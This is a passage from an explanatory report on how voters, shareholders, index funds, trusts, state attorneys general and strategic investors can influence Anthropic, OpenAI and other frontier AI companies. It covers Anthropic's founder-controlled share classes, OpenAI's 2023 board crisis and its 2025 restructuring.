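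The midterms fit parts of both accounts. AI-enabled hacks over the summer added to public unease, and the vote came soon enough for people to remember them. The local measures were preventive, which seems to count against Healy and Malhotra, but people were acting on electricity bills, noise and water use they could already observe near existing data centres. Nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe caused by an advanced model. If one happened and left elections intact, voters could punish the officials who had ignored warnings. To guard against a decisive AI capability, voters would have to reward prevention in advance, which is where the evidence for retrospective voting is weakest.

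### People without a vote

Most of the people whom American AI affects could not vote in the election. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide, so users abroad lost access because of a government they could not vote out. Local bans on data centres may also shift some burdens to people abroad. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, whose residents had no say in the votes in Ohio.

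## Founder control and index funds at Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

People in Malaysia cannot vote in US elections, but they can buy shares in most of the American companies that hold advanced AI. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026. These shares usually carry a vote, but at every one of these companies except Microsoft, the founders can outvote all other shareholders on most questions.

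### What a shareholder can do

Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually once a year, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Most elections offer one candidate per seat. An unhappy shareholder can withhold a vote or run a rival candidate, though running a rival is expensive.

Shareholders can also put a proposal of up to 500 words on the company's ballot. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, an investor qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years or $25,000 for one. Nearly all these proposals are advisory, so directors may ignore even one that wins a majority, though they risk losing votes at the next election.

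Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue directors who breach their duties. If the company is a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, its shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. At a listed company, anyone with $2 million of stock can bring that second claim. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so $2 million is little more than a millionth of the company. People harmed by its products can't bring the claim unless they own enough stock. The standard is also lenient to directors, because courts accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

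A shareholder who has lost confidence in the directors can sell. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise capital and reduces the value of employees' stock pay. But the buyer gets the voting rights and may care less about safety than the seller did.

Investors make these choices with limited information. A listed company must publish quarterly accounts and describe the main risks to its business, but securities law doesn't require it to publish safety tests of a model still in development.

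### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares and offered only Class A to the public. The table is based on the company's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
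| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

A strategic partner's Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when it sells them to an unrelated buyer. While it holds them, the partner has to rely on its contracts for influence.

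Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide a general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A result. Founders lose membership if they leave the company, die, sell too many shares or are removed by the company for cause. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the special voting power begins to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. KSL reports that Anthropic's board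 will later divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders will then need at least two annual elections to replace most of it.

### The trust and the people who choose it

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A holders, in practice the founders, elect the other three. Two of those three are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board.

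The trust has no role in daily management and cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit notes. But the four directors it elected could outvote the other three and dismiss him, and if they refused, the trust could replace them.

When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, investors worried that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could. She was probably right about the trust's legal power, which has grown since 2023, when the trust elected one director of five.

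A trust that can never disturb the chief executive would be useless as an overseer, so the general counsel's reassurance to investors should worry anyone relying on the trust. He may have been referring to the trust itself, which cannot fire anyone.

Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and none may have a financial stake in the company. Under the terms that Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve for one year at a time, so the others can remove a colleague by not re-electing them. Public shareholders have no part in choosing or re-electing trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was a gamble on the character of a few people.

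The trustees include their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz calls the group a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That criticism is serious because trustees without technical knowledge depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. But they could hire independent advisers, and their main job is to judge directors.

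### How the structure could change

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes several ways to amend the trust under its original terms. The trustees and stockholders could amend it by agreement, and the trustees and directors could amend it together until the trust could elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, though the majority required would grow over time. The article calls this power a failsafe for stockholders, and Fortune was still describing the investors' power as a "kill switch" in June 2026.

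The listing moved much of that power to the founders and employees, who, as Mowshowitz noted, can together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that any change needs substantial agreement among several parties. The two accounts are compatible because the founders cannot act without the employees. The trust could hardly restrain the founders if they could remove it by themselves, so the employees' Class E shares may protect it better than the trustees' own powers.

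How employees would vote is uncertain. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, but many of them also own stock that could lose value after a costly safety decision. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable stock sided with the chief executive against the board.

Anthropic has prepared for the possibility that the trust's Class T share passes to someone else. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Shareholders would have to go to court to enforce that duty, and the legal standard is lenient.

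The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. An independent committee would normally decide whether to nominate her again.

### How much an outside vote counts

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish its safety test results before each release, and all Class A votes are cast in favour. If the founders cast their Class F share against the proposal, it fails by 50.1 per cent to 49.9.

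Even that example is generous, because the founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express reports that each will have about 3.2 per cent of the class after the offering and 1.6 per cent of all votes. Together the seven can therefore cast

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) ≈ 61%

of the general vote, which leaves about 39 per cent for everyone else. If index funds own 20 per cent of Class A, they cast 20% × 49.9%, or roughly 10 per cent of all votes.

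Public shareholders would have much more influence if the founders could not agree how to vote the Class F share. Its votes would then follow the Class A result, so a proposal with the support of 60 per cent of Class A would win 60 per cent overall, and the index funds' 20 per cent would count in full. Public shareholders might therefore decide a dispute among the founders, which is when an independent vote would be most useful, but they cannot start such a dispute.

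The other founder-controlled companies rely on shares with ten votes each. These figures are approximate:

| Company | Founders | Stake in the company | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | Below 22% | 61% |
| SpaceX, before it merged with xAI and listed | Elon Musk | 42% | 79% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13% | 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 12% | 52% |

The Anthropic stake is an upper limit, because Class N shares also have a claim on the profits and the founders' totals include stock options. Musk's stake will have fallen as SpaceX issued new shares for the merger and the listing.

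A holder of ten-vote shares can control a company with a surprisingly small stake. If x is the fraction of all shares that carry ten votes, and the rest carry one, their holder has half the votes when

10x = 1 − x

which gives x = 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares become ordinary ones when he sells them to an outsider, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's founders have no such minimum, since the Class F share carries its 50.1 per cent regardless of what they own, but a founder who sells too much loses a place in Founder LLC.

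The comparison also favours Anthropic on board control. Zuckerberg and Musk can each elect or replace their whole board alone. Anthropic's founders can use their Class F share only if four people agree, and even then they can elect only three of the seven directors.

### What happened to proposals on AI

Outside shareholders have asked AI companies for reports on misinformation, training data and human rights, but their proposals almost always fail. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal won about 17 per cent of the vote at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet. Arjuna calculated that, among votes the founders did not control, the proposal won about 54 per cent at Meta and 46 per cent at Alphabet.

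A similar request won a larger share of the total vote at Microsoft, where no founder has voting control. In December 2024 about 36 per cent of votes supported a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. A year later roughly a quarter supported a report on how well it checks whether customers use its cloud and AI services to violate human rights. At Amazon, where Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of the shares and every share carries one vote, a 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10 per cent. Most of the other shareholders opposed it too, so Bezos's votes did not decide the result.

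In 2025 shareholders at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each rejected a request for a report on how the company oversees its use of data in AI. Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal to review whether its board was set up to oversee AI. None of these proposals asked a company to stop training or releasing a model, so voting for them carried little risk for investors. Investors might be even less willing to support a proposal that would reduce the company's revenue.

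Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under SEC rules, a company may exclude a proposal for three years if similar ones recently received too small a share of the votes. The threshold is 5 per cent after one attempt, 15 per cent after two and 25 per cent after three or more. Arjuna's figures imply that independent shareholders cast about 31 per cent of the votes at Meta. A third attempt there would need 25/31, or about 80 per cent, of the independent votes to be sure of returning to the ballot.

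### Why index funds vote but rarely press

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, are among the biggest shareholders of nearly every large American company. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, reports that the three firms' combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from about 5 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2017. Their share of the votes cast was higher, about 25 per cent, because many other shareholders do not vote. Bebchuk and Hirst extended the trend and estimated that the three could cast as much as 40 per cent of votes within two decades.

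Index funds cannot sell a company they dislike, but index providers can penalise unequal voting rights by leaving a company out. In 2017, S&P barred companies with several share classes from joining the S&P 500, but it dropped the rule in 2023. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected SpaceX's listing to show investors how new index-inclusion rules would work before Anthropic's listing.

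By Hirschman's logic, a fund that can't sell its shares should use its voice. Bebchuk and Hirst explain why it seldom tries hard to. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of an AI company, and its staff persuade the directors to make a change that raises the company's value by 1 per cent. The fund's investors gain $100 million. At an annual fee of 0.03 per cent, the manager gains $30,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index gain just as much without doing anything, so the effort doesn't attract customers either.

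A second article, *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), counted the staff who decided votes and met companies. BlackRock had 45, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, to cover thousands of companies worldwide. The three spent less than 0.2 per cent of their fees and expenses on this work. Fund managers also have a reason not to antagonise executives, who choose the firms that run their employees' pension plans.

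Two other law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, think that Bebchuk and Hirst underrate these managers. They argue that even a tiny fee on trillions of dollars adds up, and that a manager voting at thousands of companies can reuse what it learns. That defence works best for questions that come up at every company, such as whether directors attend meetings. Perhaps half a dozen companies face the question of whether an AI model might help somebody build a weapon, and answering it takes specialists.

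### The case that owning everything brings responsibility

Some legal scholars think index funds are well suited to protecting the whole economy. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School argues that a fund that already owns the whole market cannot reduce its risk by diversifying further, so it can help its investors only by reducing risks that threaten all companies at once, such as climate change or a financial crisis. An AI disaster would be another such risk.

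An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion, all listed companies together are worth $60 trillion, and a disaster would destroy a fifth of the value of each. Delaying a model's release would cost the AI company 10 per cent of its value, or $150 billion. Someone who owned only that company could lose $300 billion in a disaster, so the delay would be worth it to them only if it cut the probability of disaster by 50 percentage points. Someone who owned all listed companies could lose $12 trillion, so a cut of 1.25 percentage points would be enough.

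An index fund that owns shares in competing AI companies also has less reason to want them to race. If Alphabet releases a model a month before Anthropic and takes its customers, the fund's gain on Alphabet mostly offsets its loss on Anthropic.

There are good reasons to doubt that this incentive has much effect. A diversified owner may want faster AI, because much of the value of a large index now depends on companies that sell chips, data centres and models. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Roberto Tallarita points out that much of the damage from climate change falls on people and places outside any investor's portfolio. The same would be true of an AI disaster that killed many people in poor countries.

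The law is another obstacle, because directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to that company and its shareholders and may not sacrifice its value to protect the rest of an index fund's holdings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have wider duties and more freedom. They could lawfully do what Gordon's ideal shareholder would ask, and the founders' control would keep a shareholder with narrower interests from punishing them for it.

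Index funds that pressed several rivals to slow down together would also risk an antitrust suit. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. A hostile state attorney general would see a request that Alphabet and Meta delay training runs in much the same way.

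The funds' voting records support doubts that they will hold companies to account. BlackRock voted for 47 per cent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4 per cent three years later. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in the 2024 season. Both argued that the proposals had become too prescriptive or had little to do with financial returns. That was probably true of some proposals, but the steep fall in support also coincided with political attacks on the firms.

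### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since made it harder for shareholders to pressure companies. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that a large investor may lose the right to use a short ownership form if it makes its votes for directors depend on a policy change. The longer form is costly for a manager with stakes in thousands of companies. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. An index fund can still explain its views and vote as it likes, but it can no longer safely threaten to vote against directors unless they change course.

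The SEC also made it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. Companies used to ask SEC staff to review their reasons before excluding a proposal. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company still had to notify the SEC and the investor who submitted the proposal, but an investor who disagreed would have to sue, which someone with $2,000 of stock is unlikely to do.

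Texas went further for companies based there or listed on a Texas exchange. A 2025 law lets them accept proposals only from investors who own $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the votes, and who contact holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power. Another law lets a company require a stake of up to 3 per cent before a shareholder can sue on its behalf. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. A 3 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $30 billion, so Musk could effectively choose which shareholders could bring such a case.

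Most institutional investors rely on proxy advisers, firms that study company ballots and recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis. A 2025 Texas law requires advisers to warn clients when they base advice on anything other than financial returns, but a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against those two firms. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and asked the Federal Trade Commission to look for anti-competitive conduct. Glass Lewis had already said it would stop giving clients a standard recommendation by 2027.

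Critics of proxy advisers fairly object that two unelected private firms influenced votes at thousands of companies. But small pension funds cannot study every ballot, and without advice many will probably vote as the directors recommend. If the rules weaken shareholder proposals, lawsuits and proxy advice together, a founder who already controls the vote will face fewer difficult questions, and shareholders at companies without a controlling founder will lose some of their influence.

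### For and against founder control

Ordinary shareholders have seldom pushed companies to be more careful. The East India Company's proprietors used their votes to raise the dividend, and an AI company's investors may object when it delays a profitable model. Anthropic has made similar decisions, limiting access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking abilities and choosing not to develop image and video generators. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon other opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Founders with 50.1 per cent of the vote can make such decisions without fearing that other shareholders will outvote them at the next annual meeting.

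Founder control also makes an AI company hard to buy. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic expects its structure to hinder unwanted takeovers. A buyer who acquired every Class A share still could not elect a director against the founders and the trust. If Anthropic's models are as dangerous as its founders believe, it is reassuring that a hostile buyer could not gain control of them by buying shares on the open market.

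But the same votes protect careless decisions as well as careful ones. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Shareholders who thought this reckless would have as little power to change it as those who thought the company too cautious. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which weakens their financial motive, but like most people they would still want to win.

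At Meta, outsiders saw a problem that the founder dismissed. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. According to The Straits Times, it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Grant and Keohane's argument allows for this exception, in which harm to outsiders also costs the firm money. Independent shareholders had a reason to act early, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to block them.

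Research on companies with unequal voting rights suggests that founder control may be more useful early in a company's life than later. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that young companies with two share classes did at least as well as comparable companies with one, but became less efficient and less innovative as they aged. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing. Anthropic has set no end date for its founders' control, which lasts until at most two of them or their successors are left. Dario Amodei is in his early forties, so it could last for decades.

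## OpenAI, its board and the companies that supply its money and computing

Anthropic's founders protected themselves with a special class of share. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had no such protection in November 2023. He owned no direct stake in the company, and the board could dismiss him at any time. It did so that month, but within five days he was back in his job and three of the four directors responsible had left.

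OpenAI still has no public shareholders and does not have to publish accounts, so oversight falls to its directors, a few state officials, and the companies that supply its money and computing.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the board's first duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity.

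At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, Altman joined a board meeting and learned he had been fired, according to a timeline by The Pragmatic Engineer. Four of the six directors had decided to remove him: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Twenty-three minutes later they called Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and told him he was off the board too. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft, the largest investor, soon after the firing but gave the other investors no notice. OpenAI's managers learned of it from the announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

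Brockman resigned that evening. By Saturday, Fortune (2023) was reporting that angry investors were pressing for Altman's return. Altman wanted a new board and governance structure, which the directors refused. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

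On Monday, staff told the directors in a letter that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to move en masse to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By that evening 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to TechHQ's *OpenAI vs. Sam Altman*. Sutskever was one of them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director kept from the old one.

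### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the directors lost because the company could not run without employees and suppliers who were free to leave.

The staff had a lot of money at stake in a share sale that was now in doubt. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* reports that Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was due to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Spread evenly over 770 people, the full $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each.

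Microsoft's offer also made it much easier for OpenAI's staff to leave. A researcher who resigns in protest usually gives up colleagues, computers and unfinished work. OpenAI's staff could expect to keep all three, because Microsoft was ready to hire them together, already ran the data centres they used, and had a licence to the models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Yet Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on Altman's dismissal.

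According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the non-profit's purpose, since a board that puts humanity first has to be willing to close its own company. But closing it would have sent the researchers to Microsoft, whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders, and the work would have continued there outside the non-profit's control.

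Another explanation blames the directors' handling of the affair. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, who found that the directors had serious complaints. In the winter of 2022, for example, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The directors never explained these complaints to the staff, and even Shear, their own appointee, struggled to get written reasons from them.

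Publishing the evidence on the first day might have split the staff and would have made the letter harder to sign, but it would not have rescued the share sale or given OpenAI another source of computing. The board lacked both the persuasive case it needed and enough money to survive a few bad months.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's firing for the new board. In March 2024 it concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman regained his seat on the board.

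### The conversion of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. Two attorneys general, whose offices supervise charities, were obstacles to the plan: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Humanity's closest equivalent to a legal representative in OpenAI's affairs is therefore elected by the voters of a state of about a million people.

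Jennings opened her review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the non-profit would keep control and the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest, and the cap on profits disappeared. The foundation's control comes from special Class N shares, which let it appoint directors whatever the size of its stake. (Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote.) New investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have reduced the foundation's stake to about 22 per cent if nothing else changed.

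The main conditions come from Delaware's announcement and from the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
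- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

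The committee can halt a release before it happens, and its members have inside information. Neither Congress nor Anthropic's public shareholders have both advantages. It is less clear whether the committee would halt a release against the company's wishes. At the time of the conversion, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have two directors who serve only the foundation, one of them Kolter.

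California's safeguards also have gaps. The state gets notice of a change but would have to persuade a court to stop it. Its attorney general relied on information OpenAI supplied, though he may hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions. The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which leaves open whether someone else can also remove them. The foundation's directors may decide to give up the Class N shares.

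Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try, but its failure does little to rebut his criticism. A new board that tried again would have clearer legal powers but would face the same threat of a staff walkout.

Jennings and Bonta had the most leverage before they agreed to the deal, because OpenAI needed an answer from them. Parliament had similar leverage whenever the East India Company's charter came up for renewal, but OpenAI's new structure has no expiry date. California now has regular meetings with OpenAI and a contract it can enforce in court. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, and both states keep their ordinary powers over charities.

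### Microsoft's contract since the conversion

For years, Microsoft held exclusive rights that would last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had defined as a system that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

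The conversion required a new contract, which gave Microsoft favourable terms in return for its support. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run through 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI announced an amendment that was much less favourable to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026).

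| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | No effect on payments |
| Licence to the models | Exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft may match rival offers | Microsoft loses that right | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
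| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | Still restricted for most developer access | Allowed for every product |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI in their agreement and the process for applying it had not changed. In April they made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

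Amazon probably hastened the change. It planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft suggested it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. Microsoft had also gained the freedom to pursue AGI on its own, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the models it has built to compete with OpenAI.

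Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI also owed it $7.2 billion at the end of that quarter. Microsoft could plausibly offer to carry on without OpenAI in 2023, but if it did so now it would have to explain the loss of about a tenth of its revenue to its shareholders.

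### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to hold it to account as a donor by suing in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked for Altman's removal and for damages to be paid to the non-profit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the damages sought at $150 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts them at about $130 billion.

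On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding. California allows three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known of the plans for a for-profit arm since 2017 and had favoured them. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

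Musk said he would appeal but had not done so by August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still before the court, which had appointed a mediator. A donor with a rival AI company has a conflict of interest when he sues to protect a charity, since he would gain from crippling it whether or not he was right about the mission. But few other private parties could have brought the case.

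A stock market listing would give outsiders more information about OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). This let the regulator read a draft prospectus that the public could not. OpenAI then delayed its plans. When Brockman was asked in November whether the company would be ready in 2027, he answered "I think so", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

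### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic has already made such a disclosure, so the public knows more about its large partners. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon held 14.7 per cent of the company after the November listing and Google held 13.7 per cent. The two stakes carry no votes and were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

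Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8 per cent, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). It therefore keeps the remaining notes and the chance to profit from them. Google has an ownership limit of 14.99 per cent.

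| Investor | Stake | Say over directors | Main computing deal | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | 27% in October 2025, lower since | None; the foundation appoints them | $250 billion of extra Azure services, agreed in 2025 | MAI |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.7% | None | More than $100 billion over ten years | Nova |
| Google, in Anthropic | 13.7% | None | Up to a million of Google's own chips | Gemini |

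Amazon invests in Anthropic, which has in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own business customers. It also profits on paper when other investors raise Anthropic's valuation. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the first quarter of 2026.

### What a strategic investor can do

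None of these three companies can vote out a director, but each has other ways to put pressure on its partner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, used its legal powers in 2024 to obtain documents on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had gained revenue shares, varying consultation and control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.

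A company that supplies a developer's computing can refuse extra capacity, raise its price or give another customer priority. The FTC's staff warned that the contracts and engineering work would make it costly for a developer to switch. A supplier can have this power without owning shares in the developer. Cape Fear Advisors, citing SpaceX's prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a contract that either side can cancel. Musk, whose company develops the rival Grok models, could therefore withdraw computing for which Anthropic pays $15 billion a year.

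A contract may give an investor consent rights, which require the developer to get the investor's agreement before a merger, a restructuring or another large step. These rights check the developer in advance, but a private company holds them and uses them for its own purposes. OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft for almost a year over its conversion, and the resulting deal extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to 2032.

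An investor licensed to use a developer's models can continue without the developer, which is why Nadella's offer in 2023 was so powerful. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or the arrival of AGI. Legislators in Washington have no comparable right to learn about a model before its release.

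Exclusivity terms let an investor restrict where its partner buys computing or sells its products. Musk alleges in his remaining claims that OpenAI also limited its investors' freedom to fund competitors. Exclusivity is the easiest of these rights for a growing developer to remove, and OpenAI ended most of Microsoft's exclusive rights between January 2025 and April 2026.

**The next funding round.** OpenAI has long-term infrastructure commitments of $1.15 trillion, so it will need to raise money again, and investors can attach conditions. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of the year. Of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia both sell OpenAI computing services or hardware, so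 about two-thirds of the money came from suppliers who expect to get some of it back as sales.

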